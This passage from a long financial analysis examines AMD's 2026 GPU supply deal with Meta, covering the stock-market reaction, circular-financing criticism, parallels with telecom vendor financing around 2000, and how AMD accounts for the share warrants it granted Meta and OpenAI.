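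After subtracting the chip index's return, AMD gained about 21% in October and 7% in February. Part of the difference is due to AMD's higher starting value, which was about $321 billion before the Meta deal and $267 billion before the OpenAI deal. October's $63 billion gain was a 24% rise before subtracting the index's return, but the same gain in February would have been a 20% rise. Even in dollars, AMD gained $35 billion less in February, although the two deals involved the same number of gigawatts and shares and Meta was financially much stronger than OpenAI.

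Dilution explains little of the gap. The two warrants cover 160 million shares each, worth $26.3 billion at the price just before the OpenAI deal and $31.5 billion just before the Meta deal. Even if investors had treated every share as certain to vest, the second warrant would have cost them only $5 billion more than the first. The Daily Upside's *AMD Pops on Meta Deal that Squares with AI Sector’s Transaction Loop* pointed out that AMD had potentially promised 20% of the company to two customers (16% once AMD has issued the new shares). Meta's orders could push AMD's share price past the price targets in OpenAI's warrant as well, which adds to the cost but is unlikely to account for the remaining $30 billion.

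A better explanation is that investors learned less from the Meta deal. Before October, they did not know whether any leading AI developer would use AMD's GPUs on this scale, and OpenAI's order settled much of that question. Meta was already a customer, and AMD had long hinted that it had others besides OpenAI, which is why Morningstar called the deal "largely in line with our expectations". Nvidia's share price fits this explanation. It fell on the OpenAI news, as investors considered the threat to Nvidia's dominance, but rose slightly on the day of the Meta deal. Nvidia had signed its own large agreement with Meta a week earlier, so investors also knew that Meta would remain an Nvidia customer.

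But AMD's shares were not expensive before the announcement, and they should have been if investors had fully expected a second deal of this size. At $196.60, they were below their closing price on the day of the OpenAI announcement. They had dropped about 17% on 4 February, the day after AMD reported its results for the fourth quarter of 2025. By 18 February they were down 4.8% for the year, while the chip index was up about 15.5%, according to The Motley Fool's *Is AMD Stock a Buy Now?* (2026). Investors may have expected more customers and still marked the shares down because of the results or OpenAI's finances. Morningstar's suspicion about OpenAI gives some support to this explanation. But in that case investors should have especially welcomed a solvent second customer, which makes the modest rise harder to explain by expectations alone.

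Doubts about circular financing could explain some of the gap, although investors had also heard them before the OpenAI deal, and AMD soared anyway. Bloomberg headlined its market report on the day of that deal *Stocks Defy AI Bubble Chatter as AMD Powers Rally* (2025). The February deal differed because it gave a warrant to Meta, which, unlike OpenAI, needed no help to pay for its chips. Investors therefore had more reason to fear that other large buyers would ask for the same discount.

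This would explain why AMD's shares rose less on a deal with a stronger customer, but the share price isn't enough to confirm it. The rise would have been smaller if investors feared further discounts, but also if the deal did not surprise them much. The lack of surprise was probably the larger factor, and the evidence for it is more direct because Morningstar gave it as its own view at the time.

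### The following weeks

Analysts at the bank Mizuho warned on 24 February that rallies after supply deals with warrants often fade once the initial excitement passes. They also thought that Nvidia's developer conference in mid-March could limit AMD's gains. The OpenAI deal gives mixed support to the warning about rallies, because AMD's shares kept their gain from the first day but lost what they gained afterwards. They opened at $226.45 on 6 October, the day of the announcement, and had lost more than a third of the gain by the close. They then climbed to $264.33 on 29 October. By 21 November they had fallen back to $203.78, almost exactly their close on 6 October but well above their price of $164.67 before the deal.

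The rally after the Meta deal faded much faster. On 25 February AMD fell 1.39%, while the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and Nvidia gained 1.4%, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia had not yet published its results, so they cannot explain that day's fall. Nvidia's shares slid after it reported, and AMD's dropped with them, to about $204 on Thursday and $199 on Friday. By then AMD had lost more than four-fifths of Tuesday's $17.24 gain. AMD fell 15.4% over February, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 3.4%, according to Yahoo! Finance's *Why Advanced Micro Devices Stock Plummeted 15.4% Last Month*.

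On Monday 2 March the shares touched $190.29, their lowest since October 2025, according to Trading Economics' *Advanced Micro Devices Stock Price Hits 21-week Low* (2026). That was below their price before AMD announced the deal, so the $28 billion gain was not investors' settled judgement of what the deal was worth. The fall doesn't necessarily mean they had decided the deal was worthless, because the shares had been falling for most of February and might have fallen further without it.

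For the rest of March the shares moved in a fairly narrow range. Options Analysis Suite recorded an average price of $200.47 for the month, 2% above the close on 23 February. Nvidia's conference in the week of 16 March had no obvious effect on AMD, which traded between about $196 and $205 and ended the week slightly higher. The shares were at $203 on 31 March and had risen to $490.43 by 3 December (Stifel, 2026).

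AMD's shares closed above their 24 February closing price only once in March. They rose about 7% on 25 March, to nearly $220, and fell about 7% the next day. Each move was as large as the estimated effect of the Meta deal.

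## The closed-loop criticism, and where the cash comes from

Many critics objected more to the Meta deal's structure than to its price. They saw a closed loop in which a few AI companies pay one another to place orders. Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta* says that AMD needs Meta to validate its hardware, Meta receives AMD shares as part of the deal, AMD's share price rises on the news, "and the loop continues". Neowin called this circular investing, which it defined as companies trading assets without customers from outside the industry.

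In *AMD and Meta announce $60B, 6 GW AI partnership*, the graphics-industry analyst Jon Peddie called the deal "another circular deal, knotting together supplier and customer". Rick Heitzmann, founder of the venture capital firm FirstMark, called it "circular commerce". He told CNBC it was "wildly concerning" that nobody was sure "how much is a promise, how much is a commitment", or how Meta would earn its shares. He also warned that if the AI cycle slowed, the arrangement could burst and leave "everybody holding the bag". Khan, who reported the interview, likened such arrangements to those of the 1999 dot-com bubble because they blur the lines between a customer, a lender and a partner.

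Other observers saw the deal as ordinary procurement. The research firm EMARKETER's *Meta locks in AMD power with $100 billion deal* describes Meta as securing scarce computing power and reducing its dependence on Nvidia. It does not mention circular financing.

### Bought orders, overstated demand and shared fortunes

The critics' best-supported complaint is that AMD bought its orders. Meta earns the shares only by buying GPUs, and the two companies agreed to treat the shares as a rebate for tax purposes. Peddie concluded that demand at this price was "thin enough to require a 10% ownership concession". He added that customers have often taken stakes in their suppliers, citing the computer maker Dell, which bought into Nvidia in the 1990s. Meta's case differs because it pays only a cent a share.

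Paying for orders is not unusual, since every discount does it. A price cut lowers the seller's revenue straight away, so investors can see that the customer wanted a lower price. A rebate in shares is harder to interpret. In February, investors saw an order for up to 6 gigawatts, with no published price and a secret vesting schedule, and could easily take it as a measure of how many chips customers wanted at full price.

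Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, said in MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) that investors need to know how much of a company's revenue comes from independent customers and how much depends on investments by other companies in the same ecosystem. The concern is justified for AMD's own chips. If the warrant mainly drew orders away from Nvidia, AMD's order book overstates how well its products compete, but not the total demand for AI chips. The loop could inflate total demand only if the AI companies were supplying the money as well as placing the orders.

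Heitzmann's warning about "holding the bag" concerns another risk, that the companies will decline together. If Meta cut its spending on AI, AMD would lose orders, as any supplier with a large customer would. The warrant makes this worse because it works as a rebate that shrinks when AMD's share price falls. In a slump, AMD's chips would therefore cost Meta more after the rebate, just when Meta had less reason to buy them.

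AMD has more to lose from such a slump than Meta. ABI Research credits AMD with reserving capacity at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the only manufacturer that can make the most advanced chips in large numbers. That was a good decision while chips were scarce, but if a customer stopped ordering, AMD could be left with unused capacity or unsold inventory. Meta would lose shares it had hoped to earn, worth about 2% of its market value in February, but would still have its cash.

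### Where the cash goes

The cash that Meta spends on chips comes mostly from advertisers. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The advertisers include shops, travel companies and other businesses, and most of them do not sell AI chips or models. Meta therefore does not fit Neowin's definition of circular investing, in which there are no customers from outside the industry.

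Meta then pays AMD, and AMD passes much of the money on. AMD's production costs were half of its revenue in 2025. At that rate, if Meta paid $10 billion for a gigawatt of chips, roughly $5 billion would go to TSMC, memory makers and other suppliers. The rest would pay for AMD's engineers, other expenses and taxes, and AMD would keep the remainder as profit.

AMD issues the shares after it has shipped the chips and Meta has met the warrant's other conditions. AMD pays Meta no cash at this stage. Meta can sell the shares for cash, but that cash would come from investors on the stock market. The warrant therefore does not give Meta AMD's money to spend on AMD's chips, although it does cost AMD's existing shareholders by diluting their stakes.

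Khan wrote that AMD was "basically offering a loan" to Meta. The warrant is more generous than a loan because Meta never has to give the shares back. But it is less useful to a customer who is short of cash, because AMD hands over the shares after the purchase, while a lender provides money before it.

Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI was much closer to a loop of cash. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia said it meant to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt was installed. That averages $10 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI had spent each instalment on Nvidia's hardware, Nvidia would have got its $10 billion back and reported it as sales. In effect, it would have exchanged hardware for OpenAI shares, with no outside money.

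The two companies did not complete that plan. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round. OpenAI could still spend the money on Nvidia's products, but the amount was less than a third of the original figure and did not grow with each gigawatt OpenAI installed.

The two structures also leave the supplier with different losses if the customer's AI business fails. Nvidia would hold OpenAI shares that had lost most of their value, and some of the cash it had received for its hardware would have been its own money. AMD would keep the cash Meta had paid. Its shareholders would own a smaller percentage of the company, but AMD would not have to recover anything from Meta.

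AMD's agreement with OpenAI falls between the two. AMD gives OpenAI shares, as it does Meta, but OpenAI has to raise much of the money for its purchases from investors. It might sell AMD shares as it earns them and use the proceeds to buy more chips, or borrow against them if it could find a willing lender. It could not pay for the first gigawatt this way, because the first tranche vests only after AMD has shipped that gigawatt. How much of its later purchases the shares could cover would depend heavily on AMD's share price. If the warrant were split equally across the gigawatts and each gigawatt cost $10 billion, the shares from one would pay for all of the next if AMD traded at $375.

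The "closed loop" description fits best if OpenAI sells AMD shares to pay for AMD chips. OpenAI's orders would raise AMD's share price, and the higher price would help OpenAI pay for further orders. Even so, investors would have to keep buying the shares. If they lost confidence, AMD's share price would fall just as OpenAI lost a source of funding, and AMD might then lose the orders too.

### Whether Meta needed the warrant to pay

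Meta did not need AMD's financial help when it signed the deal. Its operations generated $115.80 billion of cash in 2025 (Meta, 2026). Meta spent $72.22 billion on capital expenditure, which left about $43.6 billion. It also held $81.59 billion in cash and marketable securities.

The Next Platform's middle estimate for the GPUs, $115.5 billion, comes to about $23 billion a year over five years. Meta spent more than that, $26.26 billion, buying back its own shares in 2025. Even the estimate of $210 billion for complete systems comes to $42 billion a year, slightly less than Meta's free cash flow in 2025.

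The surplus disappeared within months, however, as Meta increased its spending. In its first-quarter results, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026 (Meta, 2026), and by October it had raised the lower end to $135 billion. The midpoint of the October range is nearly twice what Meta spent in 2025. The table uses Meta's definition of capital expenditure, which includes repayments on certain leases. The second-quarter spending and third-quarter operating cash flow are calculated from the other figures Meta reported.

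| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $115.80 billion | $72.22 billion | $43.58 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $31.86 billion | $31.08 billion | $0.78 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $32.79 billion | $34.91 billion | −$2.12 billion |

Over those six months, Meta's operations brought in about $64.7 billion and it invested $66.0 billion, a shortfall of $1.3 billion before dividends. Cash from operations was running ahead of the previous year's pace, and third-quarter revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, so the shortfall reflected Meta's decision to spend heavily on infrastructure rather than a weakening business. Meta had $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, according to its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

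A company in that position could use extra cash, but the warrant had not provided any by 27 June because no shares had vested. Future tranches could help somewhat. At an AMD share price of $400, one-sixth of the warrant would be worth $10.7 billion, or about 8% of the capital expenditure Meta expected in 2026. That would be a valuable discount on AMD's chips and might well influence Meta's choice of supplier, but it would not determine whether Meta could afford to build data centres.

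Meta was risking its own money on AMD's chips, not money AMD had supplied, but that does not prove that the purchases are wise. Advertisers pay to reach people on Facebook and Instagram, and only some of what they pay is a return on AI. Meta says its AI investments already produce "tangible returns" by increasing engagement and improving its advertising, according to MarketWatch. Its revenue growth is consistent with this, but Meta's advertising business was growing before the current AI build-out and would probably have grown without some of it.

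### The defence of the warrant

AMD's main defence is that the warrant rewards real purchases. Meta received no shares for signing or announcing the deal. Jean Hu, AMD's finance chief, argued that this gives both companies an interest in carrying out the plan.

ABI Research largely agreed. It thought the warrants gave the customers more power but also aligned the companies' commercial interests more closely, because the shares will be a large gain for Meta and OpenAI only if AMD takes market share from Nvidia. It also thought that Meta would gain influence over AMD's future chips and that, as Su had argued, the joint software work would help AMD sell to others. This reasonably explains why AMD wanted Meta in particular, but it is a weaker argument for paying Meta in shares, since a customer that has installed thousands of AMD's GPUs already has a good reason to make their software work.

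Meta also had reasons to want AMD's chips even without a warrant. According to ABI Research, Nvidia was selling as many chips as it could produce, and customers were looking for alternatives. Verdict adds that a second supplier keeps Meta from becoming completely locked into CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. But ABI Research also found that buyers had less confidence in AMD's systems than in Nvidia's. These points suggest that Meta wanted a second supplier and that AMD paid to win a very large order.

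In *Will Meta's Customization of AMD GPUs Empower Personal Agents?*, Burke (2026) praised the deal as a new template for long-term partnerships between hyperscalers and chip companies. But the template may be bad for AMD's shareholders. If other customers adopt it, AMD will have to issue more shares to win their orders, as Arya of Bank of America feared.

The technology analyst Daniel Newman was more dismissive of the critics. "No one will care when AMD market cap goes above a trillion", he wrote in a post that Mishra quotes. Based on AMD's share count in January, a market value of $1 trillion works out to about $613 a share. That is just above the last target in the warrant, so Meta could by then have earned all 160 million shares, worth about $98 billion. Newman is probably right that shareholders whose investment had tripled would complain less. But the warrant would cost them the most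 at that point, and they could not tell from their gains whether AMD could have won the same orders for less.

AMD could answer one part of Heitzmann's criticism without changing the deal. ABI Research recommended that AMD publish at least some of the technical conditions that Meta and OpenAI must meet, so that prospective customers would learn which shortcomings AMD was fixing. Investors would also learn how difficult the shares are to earn.

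### Chip suppliers buy shares in Meta

AMD had promised Meta only shares in February, but in October it also promised cash. On 26 October 2026, five days after reporting its third-quarter results, Meta announced that it would raise $35 billion for AI infrastructure by selling $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of preferred stock that later converts into common stock. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026), Meta then increased the common stock sale to $25 billion, at $625 a share, bringing the total to $37.5 billion. It also planned to sell up to $60 billion of a new class of non-voting shares, starting in early 2027.

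Some of the buyers were Meta's suppliers. Meta's filing said that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had indicated interest in together buying up to $5 billion of the stock. EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026) noted that this interest was not binding and that the filing gave no amount for any one company. The next day Nvidia announced it would invest $3 billion and AMD $1 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, inferred that Broadcom would supply the remaining $1 billion.

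Nvidia's investment was part of a wider agreement in which Meta would use more Nvidia Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and networking equipment, and Nvidia would help Meta run its Muse language models faster and more cheaply. AMD announced its investment together with progress on Helios, the rack-sized system for Meta's new GPUs. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta had installed the first Helios systems and was testing them, and that AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future". In a statement quoted in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026), Su presented the working Helios systems as the start of a larger partnership.

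AMD would now pay cash to own part of Meta, the link that had been missing in February, while Meta paid cash for AMD's chips. Nvidia would do the same on a larger scale. Bob Lang, founder of the options-trading service Explosive Options, told MarketWatch that the suppliers had "a vested interest" in their largest customers' ability to pay for further orders. Critics could reasonably say the suppliers were helping to finance their own sales.

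The amounts were small compared with Meta's spending. AMD's $1 billion was 2.7% of the $37.5 billion stock sale and about 0.7% of the capital expenditure Meta expected for the year. The three suppliers' combined $5 billion was 13% of the sale but less than 4% of the expected capital expenditure. Even if Meta spent all of AMD's $1 billion on AMD's chips, the money would cover only 5% to 10% of the first gigawatt.

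Meta could also have found the money elsewhere. Investors ordered about five times as much common stock as Meta was offering, or around $125 billion for a $25 billion sale, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. The true demand was probably lower, because investors often request more shares than they expect to receive, and the suppliers' support may have encouraged some of it. But even if half of those orders were exaggerated, other investors could have replaced $5 billion many times over.

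The structure of the sale is further evidence that Meta was not desperate for cash. Meta sold the common stock through a forward sale, which fixes the price now and delays the payment. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), units of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to supply investors with 40 million shares, which the banks could borrow from existing owners. Meta received nothing from this first step. It will issue new shares to the banks by 19 November 2027 and expects to receive about $24.9 billion for them.

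Only the preferred stock was due to bring in money without that delay. Meta sold 250 million depositary shares, each representing a twentieth of a preferred share, at $50 each, for a total of $12.5 billion. It said it would use the proceeds for general corporate purposes. If AMD bought preferred stock, Meta received its $1 billion when that sale closed. If AMD bought common stock, Meta may have to wait until 2027 for the corresponding cash. The terms announced in October did not require Meta to spend the money on AMD's chips in either case.

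*Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) contrasts the public offering price, at which the suppliers indicated interest, with the penny a share that Meta would pay for AMD stock under its warrant. At $625 a share, AMD's $1 billion would buy 1.6 million Meta shares, which AMD could sell later, perhaps at a profit. So the October investment gives Meta financing without a discount. The warrant provides no financing, but its discount could be far larger, and that discount remains the better reason to doubt that AMD's orders reflect what customers would pay for its chips.

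The October investment therefore changes the verdict only slightly. Some cash now flows from AMD to Meta, but it is not paying for Meta's purchases, because Meta generates more than $30 billion every quarter and other investors were competing to buy its stock.

The suppliers' role could still grow. Ryan Lee of Direxion, a provider of exchange-traded funds, told MarketWatch that the AI build-out now needed more capital than was widely available, and that Meta was competing with other AI companies for money as well as chips. Ralph Schackart of the investment bank William Blair expected investors to remain wary of further fundraising by Meta, although he thought its AI business would eventually be profitable. Meta still had up to $60 billion of non-voting shares to sell. If outside investors lost interest in those shares and chip companies bought a large part of them, Meta's suppliers really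 would be sustaining its spending.

### The telecom loans of about 2000

The telecommunications industry offers a more exact parallel than Khan's comparison with the dot-com years. In the late 1990s, the network equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions of dollars to new telephone and internet companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. This practice is called vendor financing. Lucent and Nortel reported the purchases as sales before they knew whether the customers could repay the loans.

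Many of those customers earned little and needed to keep raising money. When investors stopped providing it in 2000 and 2001, a large number went bankrupt. The equipment makers then lost money on the loans and lost the customers whose orders had made their growth look strong.

Lucent's dealings with Winstar, an American company building wireless networks for businesses, are a well-documented example. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent report more revenue. The court ordered Lucent to pay about $244 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2009.

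AMD's agreement with Meta lacks the features that caused most of the damage. AMD has not lent Meta the money to buy the chips, and Meta has a large, profitable business that can pay for them. AMD's $1 billion investment in Meta stock could lose value, but Meta could not default on it, and AMD would lose most of it only if Meta's share price suffered an extraordinary collapse.

OpenAI looks more like the telecom customers because it relies on investors to fund its growth. AMD limits its risk by paying OpenAI in its own shares, and only after shipping chips. If OpenAI ran out of money, AMD could stop deliveries and would have no multibillion-dollar loan to write off. Nvidia took more risk by investing cash in OpenAI. Its OpenAI shares are even less secure than the loans Lucent made, since a bankrupt company's lenders have a claim on its assets before its shareholders do.

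But the Winstar case weakens the argument that a deal must be sound if it rewards only real purchases. Lucent delivered real equipment to Winstar, including some that Winstar did not need. A large enough reward can also lead a customer to buy equipment it does not need, even without a loan, and the warrant could be large enough at a high AMD share price. Meta's best protection against ordering too many chips is the cost of the racks, buildings and power to run them.

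Supplier loans were only part of the cause of the telecom crash. Telephone companies also built far too much capacity with money from shareholders and bondholders. Meta could likewise overbuild with its advertising revenue, its debt and the proceeds of its stock sales. AMD would then lose future orders, as Lucent did, and Meta's investors would bear most of the cost of the unused data centres.

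## How AMD's accounts record the warrant

Lucent reported sales that its own loans had helped to pay for. AMD has not lent Meta money, but Meta gets part of the price back in shares, which could still make AMD's sales look larger than they are. If AMD invoiced Meta for $10 billion of chips and gave it $3 billion of shares for buying them, reporting $10 billion of revenue would exaggerate what AMD had earned. US accounting rules remove much, but not all, of that exaggeration.

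AMD records revenue as it delivers chips, not when it signs an agreement, so the $60 billion or $100 billion in headlines about the Meta deal was not in its revenue. It was not in the future revenue AMD listed either. At the end of March 2026, a month after the deal, AMD listed only $264 million of future revenue under contracts lasting more than a year. That figure excludes contracts of a year or less, which may be how AMD classifies orders for the first gigawatt.

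### The rule on payments to customers

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, covers payments to customers in its revenue standard, Topic 606. A seller that gives a customer cash, credit or shares must normally subtract their value from its revenue, an amount accountants call contra-revenue. The exception is a payment for a distinct good or service from the customer, meaning one the seller could use separately and might have bought from another company. If the seller pays more than the good or service is worth, it subtracts the excess.

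Suppose AMD spends $50 making chips, sells them for $100, and gives the buyer $10 worth of shares. How AMD accounts for the shares depends on what they are for.

| Reason for giving the shares | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for buying the chips | $90 | $50 | $40 |
| Payment for a distinct service worth $10 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Payment for a distinct service worth $6 | $96 | $56 | $40 |

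Profit is $40 in every case, but a company that wanted to report more revenue would prefer to call the shares payment for a service. AMD could argue this because Meta's engineers helped develop the Helios rack, and Su expects their work to improve AMD's software. But Meta earns its shares by buying GPUs rather than by doing engineering, and the two companies have already agreed to call the warrant a rebate for tax purposes. That agreement does not decide the accounting, but AMD would still struggle to identify a separate service worth tens of billions of dollars.

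Unlike a cash rebate, shares can change in value before the customer earns them. A 2019 FASB amendment requires the seller to measure the contra-revenue at the shares' fair value on the grant date, normally the day the two sides agree the terms. Later changes in the share price do not affect revenue. If the $10 of shares is worth $25 by the time the buyer gets it, the seller still reports revenue of $90. Depending on how it classifies the award, the seller either records the other $15 as a cost elsewhere in its accounts or never records it.

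This could make AMD's sales look too large. The buyer in the example has paid $100 and received shares that it can sell for $25, yet the seller reports $90 of revenue rather than $75. FASB's approach is reasonable because the seller gave up something worth $10 on the day of the agreement, and any shareholder could have made the later gain. The reasoning is weaker for Meta, which does not have to buy anything after the first gigawatt. When Meta decides whether to order the sixth gigawatt, the shares' value at that time will matter to it, not their value in February 2026.

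### What AMD has disclosed

AMD's first-quarter report has one paragraph on the two warrants. AMD wrote that the warrants had no impact on its financial statements because no shares had vested by 28 March. It said it would treat them as a liability until they met certain conditions to be classified as equity.

A liability is usually money that a company owes. AMD owes Meta only shares, but US accounting rules treat some promises of a company's own shares as liabilities, depending on the terms. The company must then revalue the promise every quarter and report any increase as a loss. If the warrants later qualify as equity, the revaluation stops, and further rises in AMD's share price no longer reduce its profit. AMD did not say in the note what conditions the warrants must meet to qualify.

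AMD recorded its first charge for the warrant in the third quarter, when it began shipping the MI450. The first-quarter note might have led readers to expect the charge only once shares vested, but International Business Times reports that none had vested by the end of the quarter on 26 September. The timing fits the revenue rule, which ties a rebate to the sales that earn it. Once a seller expects a customer to complete a tranche, it records part of the cost with each shipment instead of waiting until the tranche is complete.

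The table combines the general rules with what AMD has disclosed.

| Part of the cost | When AMD records it | Share price used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warrant's value at the grant date | As the chips ship | February 2026 for Meta, October 2025 for OpenAI | Reduces revenue |
| The change in value since then, for the part earned so far | Every quarter while the warrant is a liability | The price at the end of the quarter | Reduces GAAP profit if the price rises, increases it if the price falls |
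| The new shares | When the customer meets the conditions | None | Divides profit among more shares |

The first row follows from Topic 606. AMD's first-quarter note on the warrants does not mention a reduction in revenue or give a grant-date value from which investors could estimate one. Investors know only that the grant-date value of Meta's warrant was below $31.5 billion, the market value of the shares it covers just before the announcement.

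Any increase beyond the grant-date value belongs in the second row. At $600 each, Meta's AMD shares would be worth $96 billion, and at least $64.5 billion of that, or about two-thirds of the rebate, would never reduce AMD's revenue.

If AMD had divided the warrant equally among the gigawatts, contra-revenue would be at most about $5.2 billion per gigawatt. AMD would then report at least $4.8 billion of revenue on a gigawatt invoiced at $10 billion, and at least $14 billion on one invoiced at $19.25 billion. Outsiders cannot narrow these ranges much while the vesting schedule is secret. AMD also has to judge how many of the later tranches Meta is likely to earn, and it does not disclose that judgment in the first-quarter note.

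### Amazon's warrants in Plug Power

Contra-revenue can exceed the sales it is subtracted from. In April 2017 Plug Power, which makes hydrogen fuel cells for forklifts, gave Amazon a warrant for up to about 55 million shares. Amazon would earn them in stages by spending up to $600 million on Plug's products, much as Meta earns AMD shares by buying GPUs.

The warrant reduced Plug's revenue only slightly for the first few years. On 31 December 2020, after its share price had risen sharply, Plug waived the conditions that Amazon had not yet met. The last 20 million or so shares vested at once, and Plug had to subtract about $400 million from that quarter's revenue. Because it had invoiced its customers for only about $96 million, it reported revenue of minus $316 million.

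Plug's revenue was negative because the shares it charged to the quarter were worth far more than everything it sold in that period. Customers had not returned their fuel cells, and Plug had not paid Amazon any cash. Some of the charge was for purchases Amazon had yet to make, so the quarter was extreme even for Plug.

AMD is unlikely to report negative revenue. It expected about $17 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese summary of its third-quarter investor call. The maximum of $31.5 billion for Meta's warrant averages $6.3 billion a year over five years. A waiver like Plug's would be the danger, because changing the terms of an award can require a company to measure it again at the current share price. At $490, Meta's 160 million shares would be worth $78 billion, more than a year of AMD's revenue at its fourth-quarter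 rate. AMD has no obvious reason to waive the conditions, but Plug's investors may not have expected a waiver either.

Unlike Plug, Air Transport Services Group treated its warrants as a liability, which makes it a closer match for AMD on this point. The cargo-aircraft company granted the warrants to Amazon in 2016. It revalued them every quarter and subtracted their initial value from revenue over the life of Amazon's aircraft leases. The revaluations made its GAAP profit swing with its share price, and those swings had little to do with how many aircraft it leased.

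### The $1,097 million charge

The two warrants first reduced AMD's profit in the third quarter of 2026, through a charge of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, according to Colliander's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026) on the Swedish business site Realtid. AMD earned $1.46 a share under GAAP, the standard US accounting rules, and $2.09 on its non-GAAP measure. dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026) gives GAAP net income as $2.428 billion. Ignoring tax, it would have been about $3.5 billion without the charge, so the warrants reduced AMD's profit for the quarter by nearly a third.

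The charge involves no cash because AMD will settle the warrants with new shares, so it doesn't reduce what AMD can spend on engineers, factory capacity or acquisitions. The charge is an estimate of part of what existing shareholders give up through dilution.

That cost grows when AMD's share price rises, because AMD has promised a number of shares rather than a fixed amount of money. Suppose Meta has earned the equivalent of 10 million shares. If the price rises by $50, AMD's liability increases by $500 million and its GAAP profit falls by the same amount, before tax. If the price falls by $50, AMD reports a gain of $500 million. Colliander notes that this can seem backwards. A slump in AI spending that lowered AMD's share price could therefore give it an accounting gain on the warrants while its customers were cutting their orders.

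On the third-quarter call, Jean Hu said she expected the quarterly revaluations to increase, according to a Seeking Alpha report that Colliander cites. The likely reason is that each shipment adds to the number of shares the customers have earned, so the same change in AMD's share price has a larger effect. If Meta and OpenAI had earned all 320 million shares and the warrants were still a liability, a $10 rise in the share price would cost AMD $3.2 billion, more than its net income for the third quarter.

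Hu also said that dilution would begin only when the customers met the delivery requirements and other commercial conditions. AMD expected to give more details about the timing during 2027. AMD therefore reports a cost before its shareholders' percentage of the company starts to fall, which is an unusual order.

The size of the charge gives a rough idea of how much of the warrants Meta and OpenAI had earned. International Business Times calls it a revaluation, which suggests that it covers only the increase in value since the grant dates. AMD traded at about $165 before the OpenAI deal and $197 before the Meta deal. If its shares were worth $500 at the end of the third quarter, they had gained about $320 on average:

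$1,097 million ÷ $320 per share = 3.4 million shares

This is about 1% of the 320 million shares under the two warrants. At the original prices, these 3.4 million shares would have reduced AMD's revenue by about $0.6 billion, or less than 5% of the $13.4 billion it reported. The estimate assumes that the charge contains no contra-revenue and that the two customers had earned similar numbers of shares. Colliander gives only a combined total for both customers, so the estimate could be quite wrong for Meta alone. But it shows why a $1.1 billion charge can be only a small part of the eventual total.

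### Whether the deal adds to earnings per share

On AMD's February call, Hu said the agreement would be "accretive to our non-GAAP earnings per share". Su made a similar claim in her reply to Arya but left out "non-GAAP". Leaving it out changes the claim, because the non-GAAP measure excludes the revaluation that AMD had to report in the third quarter.

AMD already left several other costs out of that measure. In its first-quarter results, AMD (2026) reported operating income of $1.5 billion under GAAP and $2.5 billion on its own measure. Nearly all of the difference came from $551 million of amortisation, which spreads the cost of past acquisitions over several years, and $487 million of shares and options for employees. The table's second-quarter figures come from the next set of results (AMD, 2026).

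| Quarter of 2026 | GAAP earnings per share | Non-GAAP earnings per share | Difference | Warrant charge per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.84 | $1.37 | $0.53 | None |
| Second | $1.38 | $1.66 | $0.28 | None |
| Third | $1.46 | $2.09 | $0.63 | $0.66 |

The third-quarter warrant charge was larger than the whole difference between AMD's GAAP and non-GAAP earnings per share. Adding back only that charge would give about $2.12 a share, slightly above the non-GAAP figure. AMD's other adjustments must therefore have lowered non-GAAP earnings by 3 cents a share, because gains or tax effects more than offset the costs it usually leaves out.

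AMD has a fair reason to leave the warrant's revaluation out of its non-GAAP results. The revaluation depends mainly on AMD's own share price, so investors learn little from it about the chip business. But the grant-date value is a price concession, like any other rebate, and AMD would overstate its profit on the chips if it left that out too. Air Transport Services Group left both parts of the Amazon warrants' cost out of its adjusted earnings. Eastmoney's summary of the call mentions only the fair-value changes, which do not affect AMD's non-GAAP results. If AMD also adds back the contra-revenue, its non-GAAP profit will be calculated as if Meta had paid the full invoiced price.

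The warrant can still lower non-GAAP earnings per share by increasing the number of shares. AMD divides its profit by a diluted share count, which includes shares it will probably issue later. In the first quarter, AMD counted 1,631 million existing shares and 19 million for employee plans, but none for Meta or OpenAI.

A company includes shares under a conditional warrant in its diluted share count only if the customer would have met the conditions had the deadline been the end of the quarter. A tranche with a $600 price target stays out while AMD trades at $490, even if investors are confident that the price will reach $600. Once Meta has met the conditions, almost every share in the tranche counts, because the one cent Meta pays per share is too little to offset the dilution. AMD's third-quarter profit and earnings per share imply a diluted count of about 1,663 million shares, compared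 with nearly 2 billion if it had included all the warrant shares.

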